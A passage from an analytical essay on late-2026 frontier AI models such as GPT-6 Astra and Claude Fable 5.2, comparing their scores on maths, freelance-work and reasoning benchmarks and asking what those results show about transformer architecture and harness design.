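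The games, however, have fixed rules and definite goals, so they don't test LeCun's claim that understanding the physical world takes something other than text. Testing a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a better way to settle that. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI greeted Astra's release with "welcome to the AGI era", but the test's organisers declined to call the model AGI.

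### Ordinary work

On the day Astra came out, Marcus predicted "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks" and said performance would be best in areas where a computer can verify the answer. Tworek had made much the same complaint about training and tests a month earlier.

The part of this that concerns verifiable tasks has held up well. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 97.6% and Sol 83.0% on the current version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems with answers a computer can check. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task, OpenAI reports in the same announcement that Astra scores 61.2, only slightly above Sol's 60.9 and below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

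The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good measure of open-ended work. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Altman had written that agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and on this evidence his prediction was too early.

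In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. Unless Anthropic has replaced the architecture without announcing it, this result shows that the 2.5% score from thirteen months earlier was not a limit of the architecture. But the best system still fell short on nearly three fifths of the projects.

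Epoch AI, a research group, ran a stricter test on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. Against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Amodei's prediction for 2026 has half come true. The models can prove unsolved theorems, but at Epoch they did not work the way a smart employee would. Tworek's point about tests also looks right, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on Epoch's real work.

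It is less clear that Tworek's remedy would close the gap. In Epoch's research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to identify the important findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. Most of these look like failures of judgement. Learning after deployment might help, since employees develop judgement partly through years of feedback on the job, but a good new employee would avoid some of these mistakes in the first week. The tests also don't run long enough to show whether a model gets better at a job over several months, which is what Tworek's prediction is about.

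Williams says the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields like maths and coding. The results fit this fairly well, but they would also fit a temporary lag, since maths training problems are much easier to produce than realistic freelance projects with reliable grades. The jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that at least part of the gap is temporary.

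### Inferring architecture from performance

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether another kind of block would have changed any of these results, because the laboratories don't publish the designs of their best models. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes Astra's gains to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't describe the model's layers. Anthropic hasn't published the layer design of the Claude models either. These models could be hybrids, as several of the largest open models are. If so, the Riemann proof would be little evidence about uniform stacks of attention blocks.

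Even if the design were published, scores would still depend on the system around the model. On ARC-AGI-3 at low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with one harness and 98.0% with the other, using the same weights. A critic who saw only the first score might have blamed the transformer for being unable to learn new rules, when the model actually lacked access to its own earlier reasoning.

Raschka also points out that developers usually train a model with one main harness in mind. Testing every model in the same neutral harness is fairer in one sense, but it may underestimate models that depend more on their own software.

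A system's success may also depend as much on its tools, its memory and the use of multiple agents as on any single forward pass. In another experiment by ARC Prize, Astra could run code, and it wrote a small library for each game. For a maze with moving guards, the library included programs to find routes, predict the patrols, and check those predictions against what happened. In OpenAI's coding software, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. Developers also run many agents as a team, so that one can check or continue another's work.

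Successes are therefore stronger evidence than failures. If a system built on transformers proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the claim that no such system could do it is false, whatever else the system contained. A failure rules out much less, because changing the training or the harness may fix it. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude was unable to prove the hypothesis when asked in August 2026 and produced a smaller result about the same function instead. Three months later Claude and Alpöge had the proof. No public evidence indicates whether a new kind of layer made the difference.

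A transformer's success at a task doesn't show that repeating one block is the best way to achieve it. A different stack of layers might have found the proof with a tenth of the computation, or done Epoch's tasks properly. To find out, a laboratory would have to train two frontier models that differ only in their layers, with the same data, reinforcement learning, tools and harness. The Allen Institute did roughly this with Olmo Hybrid at 7 billion parameters, with mixed results. No laboratory has published such a comparison for a model near the size of Astra or Fable 5.2.
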